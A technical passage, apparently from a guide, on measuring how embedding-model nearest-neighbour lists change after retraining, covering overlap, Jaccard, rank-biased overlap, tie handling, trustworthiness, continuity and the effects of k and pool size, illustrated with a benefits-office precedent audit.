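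Rettenmeier's experiments, with more than 10,000 trained models, suggest that the choice between p@n and j@n made little difference for words. He ranked 1,000 words by stability at several list lengths and measured how well the rankings at different lengths correlated. The correlations for p@n and j@n never differed by more than about 0.01. Scores in an audit may be spread less evenly than these, for instance if retraining affects only one type of claim.

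### Changes that neither score registers

Rettenmeier lists the ten nearest neighbours of the word "momentum" in each of two word2vec runs on English Wikipedia. The lists shared eight words, so overlap was 0.80 and Jaccard 0.67. Among those eight, "kinetic" and "momenta" swapped second and third place, and "energy" fell from fourth to sixth, but neither score changed because both ignore order. A finding about the order of neighbours could therefore reverse between runs even if both scores were 1.

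The two words that dropped out were "angular", which went from 9th to 11th, and "relativistic", which went from 10th to 16th. Their cosine similarities to "momentum" fell by only 0.006 and 0.008. Overlap and Jaccard would have been the same if both words had fallen to 5,000th place.

Small shifts like these can change many of the listed neighbours when candidates are almost equally close. Over 32 runs, the average cosine similarity to "momentum" was 0.650 for "inertia" and 0.633 for "momenta", and each varied by about 0.01 from run to run. Rettenmeier estimated from these figures that "inertia" would be the nearest word in 87% of runs and "momenta" in 12%. The chance that two runs agree on the nearest word is the sum of the squares of these probabilities, which is about 0.77 here. If "momenta" were farther away, agreement would be higher even if the similarities varied just as much between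 runs.

Rettenmeier tested how far the gaps between neighbours explain why some words are more stable than others. He recalculated the expected overlap at 1 as if every similarity varied by the same amount from run to run, so that only these gaps could make stability differ between words. The results correlated with the measured overlap at 0.97 or more across three embedding methods and seven languages. He concludes that neighbour scores carry practically no information about how far a word's embedding has moved.

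That conclusion rests on lists of length one and on retraining with the same recipe and nearly the same data, so it may be too strong for a new model version. The scores are still useful in an audit, because a caseworker reads a different file whenever the nearest precedent changes, however small the shift that caused it. But a low overlap for a particular decision doesn't prove that the new model treats it very differently, since the decision may just have many neighbours at nearly equal distances.

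## Weighting the top of the list: rank-biased overlap

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes the order of the neighbours into account, unlike overlap and Jaccard at k. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) proposed it in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* for comparing lists such as search results, which may go on indefinitely and share only some items.

### The definition and the reader behind it

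Let A_d be the overlap between the first d places of two lists, or the overlap at depth d. Then

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A_d

where the sum runs over d = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that the auditor chooses. The weights (1 − p)p^(d−1) add up to 1, so RBO is a weighted average of the overlaps at all depths. It is 0 for lists with nothing in common and 1 for identical lists.

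Webber and colleagues justify the weights with a simple model of a reader. She compares the first place in both lists, then the first two places, then the first three. After each comparison, she continues with probability p and otherwise stops. The chance that she stops at depth d is (1 − p)p^(d−1), so RBO is the expected overlap at her stopping depth. Her average stopping depth is 1/(1 − p) (Yordanov, 2024, *On the Extrapolation of Rank-Biased Overlap and the Assumption of Constant Agreement*), which is 2 places for p = 0.5, 10 for p = 0.9 and 20 for p = 0.95.

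In the invented example, the list a, b, c, d, e became b, a, c, f, g. The overlaps at depths 1 to 5 are 0, 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.6. At p = 0.9, the first five weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081, 0.073 and 0.066, so the weighted sum of the overlaps is 0.265. This sum covers only the five places the auditor can see.

*A Probabilistic Account of the Uncertainty Due to Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Chládek, 2025) rewrites the sum to run over shared cases instead of depths, which makes the effect of a swap easier to see. A shared case counts at every depth from the worse of its two ranks onward, because by then it has appeared in both lists. At p = 0.9, a shared case adds 0.256 to RBO if its worse rank is 1, 0.156 if it is 2, 0.111 if it is 3, and 0.043 if it is 7.

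At p = 0.9, the first ten ranks carry about 86% of the weight, while depths 1 to 10 carry only 65%. The two figures differ because cases in the first ten ranks also count in the overlap at every greater depth.

In the example, the worse rank is 2 for both a and b and 3 for c, so the three together contribute 0.42. If a and b had not swapped places, the three would have contributed 0.52. The swap at the top therefore lowers the score by 0.10, whereas a swap between two shared cases in fourth and fifth place would lower it by about 0.02.

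Since only the worse rank matters, a case that falls from first to fifth place contributes the same as one that is fifth in both lists. Rank-biased alignment, a newer score, uses the average of the two ranks. Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues (2025), in *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings*, include both scores in their software package, rbstar. Rank-biased alignment is probably the worse choice for an audit where first place matters. At p = 0.9, swapping a and b lowers it only from 0.2710 to 0.2707, because both cases then have an average rank of 1.5 and the gain of one nearly cancels the loss of the other.

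### What a truncated list leaves open

The sum over the observed depths can't serve as the score by itself. With p = 0.9, two identical lists of five would score only 0.41, because 59% of the weight lies beyond depth five. Webber and colleagues give a lower bound, an upper bound and an estimate between them.

For the lower bound, the auditor assumes that the lists share no further cases. Cases a, b and c still count at depths 6, 7 and beyond, though they make up a shrinking fraction of the places, and this gives the 0.42 found above. For the upper bound, she assumes that every unmatched case appears in the other list as early as it can. Then d and e are sixth and seventh in the new list, f and g are sixth and seventh in the old one, and the lists agree fully from depth 7 on. This gives 0.85. The difference between the bounds, called the residual, shows how much the unseen places could change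 the score.

The extrapolated score assumes that the overlap at the last seen depth, A_k, stays the same at all later depths. For two lists of length k, the score is the seen part plus p^k × A_k. In the example, that is 0.265 + 0.59 × 0.6, or about 0.62.

All four figures depend on p:

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen part | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Lower bound | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
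| Extrapolated score | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Upper bound | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

At p = 0.5, the first place has half the weight, so the swap lowers the extrapolated score to 0.46, and places after the fifth hardly affect it. At p = 0.99, five places are far too few to determine the score. The extrapolated score of 0.60 is almost the same as plain overlap at 5, and the true value could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

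An audit that reports "an RBO of 0.62" is hard to check unless it says whether that figure is the extrapolated score or one of the bounds. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, describe the extrapolated score as the one researchers typically report. The rbstar package, however, prints the lower bound as "score", with the upper bound beside it. For the same two lists, an auditor who used the extrapolated score would publish 0.62, while one who used rbstar's "score" would publish 0.42. The two figures also differ in a null run, where an unchanged model should agree with itself. At p = 0.9, two identical lists of ten have an extrapolated score of 1 but a lower bound of 0.86, which an auditor could mistake for a fault in her setup.

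Reports should also state the value of p, because software uses a default if the user doesn't set one. The documentation for an add-on to PyTerrier, a toolkit for search experiments, gives a default of 0.99. According to PyTerrier's *Rank Biased Overlap (RBO)* page, version 0.3.1 fixed a bug that made the function ignore the user's choice of p. Anyone who used the previous version should rerun the comparison.

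The extrapolated score rests on an assumption that Yordanov calls inflexible, since the overlap may be rising or falling when the list ends. He simulated 5,000 pairs of rankings of 2,000 items, kept at most the first few dozen places visible, and compared the usual extrapolation with three alternatives. One reused the estimate from the previous depth, and the other two fitted a curve to the visible overlaps. None of the alternatives solved the problem, because the simpler ones barely picked up the trend in the visible part and the more flexible ones followed it so closely that they risked extending accidental patterns into the hidden part.

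An auditor of embeddings can mostly avoid the problem because she has both sets of vectors and can sort the whole pool, whereas someone comparing two public search engines may see only the first page of results. For two lists of equal length k, the residual can't exceed p^k, the total weight of the depths after the last one seen. At p = 0.9 that limit is 0.35 for lists of 10, 0.005 for lists of 50 and 0.00003 for lists of 100. With 50 or more places, the choice between lower bound, extrapolated score and upper bound changes the second decimal by at most one. Webber and colleagues also designed the bounds so that they can only tighten as the lists get longer, whereas overlap at k may rise or fall as k grows.

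### How p takes the place of k

RBO doesn't require a single cut-off k, but the auditor still has to choose something equivalent, as averaging over cases shows.

Write O(d) for the average of A_d over all audited cases. This is overlap at k, with k = d. RBO adds up the depths for each case using the same weights, so the order of the two averages doesn't matter, and

mean RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × O(d)

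The mean RBO of an audit is therefore a weighted average of overlap at k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This doesn't hold for Jaccard, which isn't a linear function of the number of shared cases. If an auditor publishes the curve of overlap at every k from 1 to 50, readers can calculate RBO from it for any p up to about 0.9, with an error of at most 0.005, and they also get more information than a single RBO figure would give them.

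The chance floor follows from the same equation. Two unrelated spaces have an expected overlap of d/(n − 1) at depth d, where n is the size of the pool. The weighted average of d is the reader's average stopping depth, 1/(1 − p), so the floor is about

1/((1 − p)(n − 1))

The floor is only approximate because overlap can't exceed 1, which matters when the reader might reach the end of the pool. With p = 0.9 and a pool of 1,001 cases, the floor is 0.01, the same as for overlap at 10. If the auditor extrapolates from lists of length k, the overlap stops growing at depth k and the floor falls to (1 − p^k)/((1 − p)(n − 1)), which is 0.0065 for lists of ten.

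This result requires the same pool for both models, so the auditor can use the formula when she has embedded the same cases with both. RBO is also meant for rankings that may come from different collections, and the expected score then depends on how many items the collections share. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *How do Ties Affect the Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Overlap?*, wrote that they knew of no reference value for independent rankings, which makes the size of a score or a residual hard to interpret. Earlier that year, Dragnev (2024), in *Average Rank-Biased Overlap between independent rankings*, had estimated such values by simulation, varying p, the length of the lists and the proportion of items the collections share.

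Setting p to 1 − 1/k gives RBO the same average depth and score expected by chance as overlap at k, but the two scores can still differ. At p = 0.9, depths 1 to 7 have just over half the weight, and depths beyond 20 have 12%.

The choice of p can reverse a comparison. Suppose one retrained model turns a, b, c, d, e into a, b, c, f, g, keeping the top three in order and replacing the other two. A second model keeps all five cases but reverses their order, giving e, d, c, b, a. At p = 0.9, the second model scores slightly higher, with an extrapolated score of 0.74 against 0.72 for the first. At p = 0.5, the first model scores 0.96 and the second 0.15. Most of the reversed list's score at p = 0.9 comes from the extrapolation, under the assumption that the full agreement at depth 5 continues at greater depths.

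The reader model lets the auditor choose p from evidence. If the search tool's logs show that caseworkers look at three decisions per search on average, 1/(1 − p) = 3 gives p = 0.67. Caseworkers won't fit the model exactly, because it assumes the same chance of stopping after every result, and someone who sees ten results on a page is probably more likely to stop after the tenth than after the ninth. But a value of p based on the logs is easier to defend than a software default. The auditor should set p before she scores the retrained model, as she would k, and report the score for one other value so that readers can see how much the score depends on p.

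### Tied neighbours

Two neighbours at exactly the same distance from a case have no order, so a score that depends on order needs a rule for ties. Ties can come from identical texts or from quantisation, which saves memory by storing each number in a vector with fewer bits, at the extreme just one. With one bit per number, two vectors of 768 numbers can differ in 0 to 768 positions, so only 769 distances are possible. In a pool of 10,000 cases, even if the other 9,999 are spread evenly over those distances, about 13 fall at each one. Rounding similarities to two decimals before saving them has much the same effect.

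Ties affect overlap at k only at the end of the list, but they can affect RBO at any rank. Suppose a and b are tied for first place in both models, and the models agree on everything else. If both spaces break ties by file number, RBO is 1. If the file numbers are reversed in one space, the first places no longer match and RBO drops to 0.9 at p = 0.9, even though the distances give no basis for either order.

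Corsi and Urbano compare three ways of handling the ties inside the formula, which they label w, a and b.

Webber and colleagues' w-variant gives all tied cases the top rank of their group, as a sports table does when two athletes share second place. The first d ranks can then contain more than d cases, so the overlap becomes twice the number of shared cases divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. In the example, both sets at depth 1 are {a, b}, so the overlap there is 1.

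The a-variant averages RBO over all the ways of breaking the ties. It can be computed without listing every order, which would take far too long for heavily tied rankings. If a tied group runs from rank t to rank u, and the depth d falls inside it, each of its cases has a chance of (d − t + 1)/(u − t + 1) of being in the first d places. To get the overlap at depth d, the auditor multiplies each case's chance in one list by its chance in the other, adds up the products and divides by d. In the example, a and b each have a chance of 1/2 in each list, so the overlap at depth 1 is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. RBO is then 0.95, halfway between the values for the two arbitrary orders.

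The b-variant divides the same sum of products by a smaller number when there are ties, to allow for the missing information. The divisor is the square root of the sum of the squared chances for one list, multiplied by the same quantity for the other list. Here the divisor is 0.5, so the overlap at depth 1 is 1 again. With this variant, any ranking scores 1 against itself, however many ties it has.

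In their first paper, Corsi and Urbano recommended the w-variant for items that are truly equal, but did not choose between the other two for items whose true order is unknown. In their second, they advised strongly against the b-variant. They had found a pair of short rankings for which it gave 0.869, although no way of breaking the ties could give more than 0.831.

For embeddings, this distinction would put ties between exact copies under the w-variant, because the model treats the copies as the same. Ties between quantised vectors would fall under the a-variant, because rounding removed the order the original vectors had. If the office still has the unrounded vectors and wants to know about the model rather than the tool, the auditor can also go back to those vectors.

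The a-variant assumes that the last listed case isn't tied with the first one left out. If a tied group straddles the cut-off, the auditor should extend the list to include the whole group. The two lists may then differ in length, and Corsi and Urbano found that when they do, the extrapolated a-variant isn't exactly the average over all orders. Their second paper gives a corrected formula, which agrees with the old one when the lengths are equal.

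The effect of ties on RBO depends on how many there are and how near the top they occur. Corsi and Urbano's first paper compared 9,256 pairs of tied result lists from web search experiments held between 2009 and 2014. The choice of tie-handling method changed RBO by more than 0.01 in about 12% of these pairs, and in about 70% of pairs of simulated rankings where on average 54% of the items were tied. Lists from full-precision embeddings with the duplicates removed should have far fewer ties than either dataset, so the problem may not arise, and counting the ties would show whether it does.

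As Chládek shows, longer lists reduce the uncertainty from unseen places, but the uncertainty from ties near the top remains. Corsi and Urbano's second paper gives a procedure for finding the tie orders with the lowest and highest scores. They applied it to two versions of a search system, the second built to run faster, and imagined a rule that RBO should stay above 0.99. Of the 50 queries, 44 passed when they allowed only for unseen places, but only 37 passed when they also assumed the worst order of the ties. The second version was as accurate as the first on all but one query, so a worst-case rule can be much too strict. Chládek's thesis estimates how the possible scores are distributed, which gives a confidence interval to use instead of the two extremes.

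### Rank similarity, which scores only the shared cases

Klabunde and colleagues describe another score that takes order into account, called rank similarity. It uses only the m cases that appear on both lists. If such a case has rank r in one list and r′ in the other, it adds

2 / ((1 + |r − r′|) × (r + r′))

The first factor in the denominator penalises a change of rank, and the second gives cases near the top more weight. Dividing the sum by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m makes identical lists score 1. In the running example, a, b and c each add 1/3, and dividing their total of 1 by 1.83 gives 0.55.

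This happens to be close to the extrapolated RBO of 0.62, but the two scores can differ widely. Suppose two lists of ten have the same case in first place and nothing else in common. Rank similarity is then 1, the highest possible score, but overlap is 0.10 and extrapolated RBO at p = 0.9 is 0.27. RBO counts every depth at which the lists fail to match, while rank similarity ignores the replaced cases. Klabunde and colleagues warn that rank similarity can be high when the lists share almost nothing.

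Rank similarity isn't a pure measure of order either. If the only shared case is tenth in both lists, the score is 0.1, even though the case has the same rank in both.

Their survey also describes a remedy, multiplying rank similarity by Jaccard. The pair of lists with only a first place in common then scores 0.05, and the running example scores 0.43 × 0.55, or 0.23. The product is low when either the membership or the order has changed, but the auditor needs to see both factors to know which. When a case has no shared neighbours, the rank similarity formula divides zero by zero, and the product should be set to 0. Software that treats the result as missing and skips the case would raise the average by leaving out the cases whose neighbours have all changed.

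## Measuring how far neighbours moved: trustworthiness and continuity

Trustworthiness and continuity measure how many ranks each neighbour moved. Overlap and Jaccard at k count every new neighbour the same, whether it ranked just outside the old list or near the bottom of the pool. Rank-biased overlap gives very little weight to ranks that far down.

*Quality assessment of nonlinear dimensionality reduction based on K-ary neighborhoods* (Lee and Verleysen, 2008) credits trustworthiness and continuity to a 2001 paper by Jarkko Venna and Samuel Kaski. Venna and Kaski wanted to judge projections, which show high-dimensional data on a flat display. A projection can't preserve every distance, so a viewer needs to know whether points that are close together on the display are also close in the data.

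Kaski, Nikkilä and colleagues (2003), in *Trustworthiness and metrics in visualizing similarity of gene expression*, measured errors in ranks because they thought a count of false neighbours was too rough to separate one projection method from another. They called the choice of ranks arbitrary. *ScaleMAP* (2026), which presents a newer projection method, reports trustworthiness and continuity alongside the share of neighbours kept, because that share doesn't distinguish a small rank error from a large one.

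### The formula and its worst case

Take a case whose new neighbour list includes some cases that were not on its old list. Let r be the rank of such a newcomer in the old space, so that r − k is the number of places by which it missed the old list. Then

trustworthiness = 1 − 2/(nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ (r − k)

where the sum runs over all the newcomers of all n cases. A neighbour that is on both lists adds nothing to the sum, even if it fell from first place to last.

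The factor in front of the sum makes the worst possible retraining score 0. Old ranks run from 1 to n − 1, so the worst new list consists of the k cases that were farthest away, with old ranks n − k to n − 1. Their excess ranks run from n − 2k to n − 1 − k and average (2n − 3k − 1)/2. The worst total for one case is therefore k(2n − 3k − 1)/2. *Channel Chart Location Privacy Based on Geo-Indistinguishability* (2026), a study of maps built from radio signals, writes this total as a separate factor.

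In the running example, the list a, b, c, d, e became b, a, c, f, g, so overlap is 0.60 regardless of where f and g ranked before retraining. With a pool of 1,000 decisions and k at 5, the largest possible total of excess ranks is 4,960. If f and g were sixth and seventh before retraining, their excess ranks are 1 and 2, and the case scores 1 − 3/4,960, or 0.9994. If they were at ranks 400 and 900, their excess ranks are 395 and 895, and the score falls to 1 − 1,290/4,960, or 0.74.

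*Channel Charting* (2018) defines the overall score as the plain average of the scores for single cases. An auditor who scores only a sample of cases should therefore average over the sample, but keep n in the worst total at the size of the whole pool. Kaski and colleagues used the scores for single cases to find the genes that their display misplaced most, and analysed those genes separately. An auditor can also list the decisions with the lowest scores, but leaving them out of the average would inflate the new model's score.

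The derivation assumes that none of the k farthest cases was already on the old list, which requires k to be below n/2. For larger k, Lee and Verleysen replace the worst total with (n − k)(n − k − 1)/2. The *trustworthiness* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, raises an error unless k is below n/2.

Some papers go beyond this limit. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) gives the condition as k < (2n − 1)/3, which only keeps the denominator of the ordinary formula positive. Between the two limits the score can fall below 0, and with 80 items and k at 50 the worst case would score −0.93. Above the looser limit the denominator is negative, so errors push the score above 1. *Multidimensional scaling informed by F-statistic* (2026) prints the ordinary formula but also reports results with k at about 75% of the data, which make sense only if its software switched to the other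 worst total. An audit with k at 10 will have this problem only when it searches within a very small group.

### Old to new and new to old

Continuity has the same formula with the spaces exchanged. It penalises each neighbour that is in the old list but missing from the new one, using that neighbour's excess rank in the new space.

For a projection, the two scores measure two kinds of mistake. The original data are the standard, so a new neighbour in the projection is a false one, and a lost neighbour is one that the projection fails to show. After retraining, neither space is the standard. The same is true in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, which compares control policies for simulated robots. It arranges the policies in one space by how well they meet several objectives and in another by how they behave, and uses the two scores to find where the arrangements disagree.

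To measure continuity, an auditor takes the precedents on the old model's list and looks up where the new model ranks them. Trustworthiness uses the reverse lookup, from the precedents caseworkers see now to their ranks under the old model, so swapping the two models swaps the scores.

Trustworthiness and continuity can differ a lot. Suppose f and g come from ranks 400 and 900, but d and e slip only to sixth and seventh. Trustworthiness is then 0.74 and continuity is 0.9994. The new model has put two formerly distant decisions next to the claim but kept its old neighbours close. If instead f and g were sixth and seventh and d and e fell to 400 and 900, the two values would swap. Caseworkers would then see nothing very surprising, but two precedents that the earlier audit may have named would rank so low that nobody would come across them.

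Kaski and colleagues argued that trustworthiness matters more when people explore data, since a false neighbour on a display misleads them, while a missing one only means they may overlook something. This argument applies less well to a repeat audit, where the first task is usually to check findings about the old neighbours, because continuity is the score that tracks those neighbours. Trustworthiness matters more for deciding whether the new lists need their own audit.

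Venna and Kaski (2006), in *Local multidimensional scaling*, compare the two scores to precision and recall, which measure the share of a search's results that are relevant and the share of relevant items that it found. The comparison is only approximate. As Lee and Verleysen point out, both lists have k places, so each lost neighbour is replaced by exactly one new one. Precision and recall at k therefore both equal the overlap. Trustworthiness and continuity differ only because they weight each change by distance.

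*Self-motion as a structural prior* (2025), a study of how artificial networks learn maps of their surroundings, combines trustworthiness and continuity in a harmonic mean, an average that stays closer to the lower value. In an audit this would hide the direction of the change, because values of 0.74 and 0.9994 have the same harmonic mean, 0.85, as two values of 0.85.

Scikit-learn has a function for trustworthiness, with a default k of 5, but none for continuity. The function's first argument is the space that supplies the ranks, so passing the old vectors first gives trustworthiness, and swapping the arguments gives continuity. According to the documentation, the chosen distance applies to the first space. An auditor who wants cosine similarity in both spaces should scale all vectors to length one beforehand, so that Euclidean distance gives the same ranking.

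Neighbour lists alone aren't enough to calculate either score. To find the old rank of f, the auditor must count how many cases were closer to the claim than f was, which requires the old vectors for the whole pool. If the office kept only each decision's top ten, she can still calculate overlap but not how far the newcomers moved. Ties need a rule here too. Kaski and colleagues treat all possible orders of tied cases as equally likely and average the error over them.

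### Unrelated spaces score about a half

Overlap between two unrelated spaces is close to 0 in a large pool, but trustworthiness is close to 0.5. When k is small, a newcomer on a randomly drawn list comes on average from the middle of the old ranking, and the worst possible newcomers come from the end, so the penalty is about half the maximum. The exact chance floor is

1 − (n − k)(n − k − 1) / ((n − 1)(2n − 3k − 1))

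The chance floor for trustworthiness is 0.501 when n = 1,000 and k = 5. In large pools it stays between 0.50 and 0.56 for every k below n/2 and peaks at k = n/3. Continuity has the same floor. Like the floor for overlap, it holds even if some cases are neighbours of very many others.

Kaski and colleagues got a score of about 0.5 by simulating random neighbourhoods, and described it as the theoretical worst case. Scores can fall below that, down to 0, but only if the new model's neighbours are systematically the cases that the old model put farthest away, which ordinary retraining should not cause.

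A score of 0.74 is therefore slightly less than halfway from the chance floor to perfect agreement, so it is less reassuring than it looks. The overlap also limits how low a single case's trustworthiness can fall. With three of five neighbours kept and a pool of 1,000, it can't fall below 0.599, because only two of the five places can go to distant cases. In general, when k is small compared with the pool, a case's trustworthiness lies between roughly its overlap and 1.

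### A near-perfect score with no neighbours in common

Auditors are most likely to misread scores at the upper end of that range. Suppose the pool holds 10,000 decisions, k is 10, and retraining replaces all ten neighbours of a case with those previously ranked 11 to 20. The excess ranks are 1 to 10, which add up to 55. The largest possible total is 99,845, so trustworthiness is 1 − 55/99,845, or 0.9994, even though overlap is 0.

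If this happened to every case, an auditor who reported only trustworthiness would publish an almost perfect score for a model that had replaced every precedent on every list. The score is also the same, to four decimals, as in the running example when f and g were sixth and seventh and three of the five neighbours stayed.

The cause is the size of the pool. The worst total is roughly k × n, so the cost of moving a neighbour by a fixed number of places shrinks in proportion as n grows. With all ten neighbours replaced, the effect is as follows:

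| Pool size | Score if the newcomers were at ranks 11 to 20 | Average old rank of newcomers needed to bring the score down to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9944 | 59 |
| 10,000 | 0.99945 | 509 |
| 100,000 | 0.999945 | 5,009 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999945 | 50,009 |

This behaviour is reasonable for some questions. If the pool grows tenfold with cases of the same kind, a decision at rank 400 will end up near rank 4,000, but its penalty as a newcomer will hardly change, because trustworthiness measures how far a neighbour moved relative to the size of the pool. But a caseworker who reads only ten results will miss a precedent at rank 15, whatever the size of the pool.

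It also means that trustworthiness values from pools of different sizes aren't directly comparable. The example in scikit-learn's documentation reduces 100 artificial points from ten dimensions to two and scores 0.92 with k = 5, which corresponds to a total excess of about 37 ranks per point. In a pool of 10,000, the same score would correspond to about 4,000 ranks per point.

An auditor can undo the scaling if she has both scores. The average excess rank of all the newcomers in an audit is

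(1 − trustworthiness) × (2n − 3k − 1) / (2 × (1 − overlap))

This formula gives 645 for the running example with f and g at ranks 400 and 900, and 5.5 for the ten near misses. Getting 5.5 requires trustworthiness to at least five decimals, because rounding it to 0.9994 would change the result to 6. The same formula with continuity gives the average number of places by which lost neighbours missed the new list. These averages are much easier to explain to a benefits office than a score of 0.9994.

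### One matrix behind several scores

Lee and Verleysen showed that overlap, trustworthiness and continuity can all be computed from a single table, the co-ranking matrix. It has a row for each old rank and a column for each new rank, both from 1 to n − 1. The entry in row 4 and column 6, for example, is the number of cases whose fourth neighbour before retraining is their sixth neighbour afterwards. If the rankings don't change, every nonzero entry lies on the diagonal.

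Cutting the matrix after row k and column k gives four blocks. With d and e anywhere below fifth place, the running example fills them like this:

| | New rank 1 to 5 | New rank 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Old rank 1 to 5** | a, b, c | d, e |
| **Old rank 6 or more** | f, g | all other cases |

Overlap is the sum of the top left block divided by the product of k and the number of cases. Trustworthiness uses the bottom left block and weights each entry by how far its row is below row k. Continuity uses the top right block and weights each entry by how far its column is to the right of column k. None of the three uses the bottom right block, so a retraining that rearranged only distant cases would leave them all at 1.

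The top left block also records changes in order, which these three scores don't use. Lee and Verleysen split the block into neighbours that kept their rank, moved up or moved down. In the example, c kept its rank, b moved up and a moved down, so each group contributes 0.20 to the overlap of 0.60.

Lee and Verleysen used the matrix to argue against weighting by distance. They spread 1,000 points over a hollow sphere, with and without noise, and flattened it by two methods. One tends to crush the sphere, which makes distant points neighbours, and the other tends to tear it, which separates neighbours. Flattening the noise also caused many small intrusions, even with the method that tears. An unweighted count showed these intrusions, but the few large errors from the tears dominated the weighted scores. They concluded that any weighting is arbitrary and that unweighted fractions are sufficient.

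For an audit, the second half of that conclusion goes too far, because unweighted overlap treats a newcomer from rank 6 the same as one from rank 900. But the objection to averages is sound. One newcomer from rank 900 lowers trustworthiness as much as 895 newcomers from rank 6, so a few extreme cases can determine the score for a whole audit. A histogram of the newcomers' old ranks avoids this problem, and the auditor can read it from the first k columns of the matrix.

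### Subtracting chance from overlap

The local continuity meta-criterion (LCMC) has a confusingly similar name to continuity, but it is a version of overlap. Chen and Buja (2009), in *Local Multidimensional Scaling for Nonlinear Dimension Reduction, Graph Drawing and Proximity Analysis*, define it as overlap at k minus the overlap expected by chance:

LCMC = overlap − k/(n − 1)

A score of 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative score means agreement below chance. In the running example, the correction is only 0.005, which gives a score of 0.595. The correction also barely changed Chen and Buja's curves for k between 4 and 150 on a set of 1,965 photographs of one man's face. They got a more useful comparison by subtracting the overlap that an ordinary projection method achieved on the same photographs.

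The correction matters more in small pools. In the earlier example of 41 decisions with k at 10, where the chance floor is 0.25, an overlap of 0.40 becomes an LCMC of 0.15. Perfect agreement would be only 0.75, which makes the number awkward to read. Kraemer, in *Package {coRanking}*, documents a rescaled version that is 0 for a random embedding and 1 for perfect agreement at every k:

((n − 1) × overlap − k) / (n − 1 − k)

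The 41 decisions then score 0.20.

Liang, Chenouri and Small (2017), in *A New Method for Performance Analysis in Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, start from rank correlation, which measures how well two orders agree and has an expected value of 0 for unrelated spaces. They calculate it within each neighbour list and assign one tied rank to all unshared neighbours. Unlike trustworthiness, their score is sensitive to the swap of a and b. But because of the tied rank, one version (based on Kendall's correlation and the new list) is 0.70 for the running example whether f and g came from ranks 6 and 7 or from 400 and 900.

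### Choosing how large a move to tolerate

Lueks, Mokbel and colleagues (2011), in *How to Evaluate Dimensionality Reduction?*, criticise overlap because k determines both which neighbours matter and which changes count as errors. With k at 10, a neighbour that falls from 10th to 11th place counts as an error, but one that falls from 1st to 10th does not. They illustrate this with a row of 20 evenly spaced points in which some neighbouring points change places. No rank changes by more than four, but raising k above four doesn't keep the overlap at 1, because points still cross the cut-off.

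Trustworthiness and continuity solve half of this problem. With k = 10, a neighbour that falls from 10th to 11th place lowers continuity only slightly, but one that falls from 1st to 10th still doesn't lower it at all.

Lueks and colleagues replace k with two numbers. The first sets the size of the region of interest, and a neighbour is considered if it ranks within that many places in either space. The second is the tolerance, the largest change in rank the auditor will accept. The score is the number of these neighbours whose rank changed by no more than the tolerance, divided by the size of the region and averaged over cases.

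They describe the result as lying between 0 and 1, but the formula as printed doesn't guarantee this. In the running example, suppose the region is 5, the tolerance is 2, f and g used to rank sixth and seventh, and d and e rank sixth and seventh now. All seven cases moved by at most two places, so the score is 7/5, or 1.4. If f and g came from ranks 400 and 900 instead, the other five cases are still within the tolerance, and the score is a perfect 1 even though f and g moved hundreds of places. Dividing by the number of distinct cases on the two lists, as Jaccard does, gives 1 for the first version and 0.71 for the second.

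With that change, the score suits an audit better than trustworthiness in one respect, because the tolerance is a fixed number of places and doesn't grow with the pool. Suppose the ten neighbours in the near-miss example swapped places with the next ten in order, changing every rank by exactly ten. The case would score 0 with a tolerance of five places and 1 with a tolerance of ten, whether the pool had a thousand decisions or a million. The auditor has to justify the tolerance, and could reasonably start from how far down the results caseworkers usually read.

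## Choosing k and the size of the case pool

Every score described so far depends on k (or, for rank-biased overlap, p) and on the pool size, n. Changing either number can change a score substantially, even if both models stay the same.

### How fine a distinction the score tests

The fraction k/n sets how fine a distinction the score tests. A claim's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1% of a pool of 1,000 decisions, but in a pool of 100,000 they are the nearest 0.01% and resemble the claim much more closely. Two models can agree at 1% just by placing a refused housing claim among other housing claims. The larger pool may hold hundreds of refused housing claims, so the models have to agree on which ten are closest.

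Koepke and colleagues measured how much closer the nearest neighbours get as the pool grows. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and searched for each one's neighbours, first among those 1,024 and then among a million. In the image model DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91. For captions in the language model OpenLlama, it rose from 0.50 to 0.76.

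Enlarging the pool can lower the overlap between two models' nearest neighbours. Given a picture of a car, both models may pick the same second car from a small pool because nothing else is closer. In a large pool, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are reasonable, but overlap counts them as a mismatch.

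### Why neighbours crowd together

Embedding spaces leave very little room between one neighbour and the next. Suppose the cases around a given case lie evenly and vary in D independent directions. D is the intrinsic dimension, which is usually much smaller than the number of coordinates in the vector. The number of cases within distance r is then proportional to n × r^D, just as the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius. Setting that number equal to k gives the distance to the k-th neighbour:

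r_k ∝ (k/n)^(1/D)

Doubling k multiplies the distance to the kth neighbour by 2^(1/D), where D is the dimension. The 20th neighbour is 41% farther away than the 10th in two dimensions, but only 3.5% farther at D = 20. For unit vectors at D = 20, if the 10th neighbour has a cosine similarity of 0.80, the 20th has 0.786, and neighbours 11 to 19 fall between them. In Rettenmeier's word2vec runs, a single similarity varied by about 0.01 from one run to the next, which is most of that 0.014 gap.

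The same assumptions give a rough estimate of the overlap. Let retraining multiply each distance by its own random factor, with a typical change of s (strictly, the standard deviation of the logarithm). Describe each candidate's position by u = D × ln(r/r_k), so that k × e^u cases lie within u and the old list ends at u = 0. Retraining adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation Ds to every u. The new list must again hold k cases, which puts its cut-off at −(Ds)²/2, and the share of old neighbours inside it is

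overlap ≈ 2Φ(−Ds/2)

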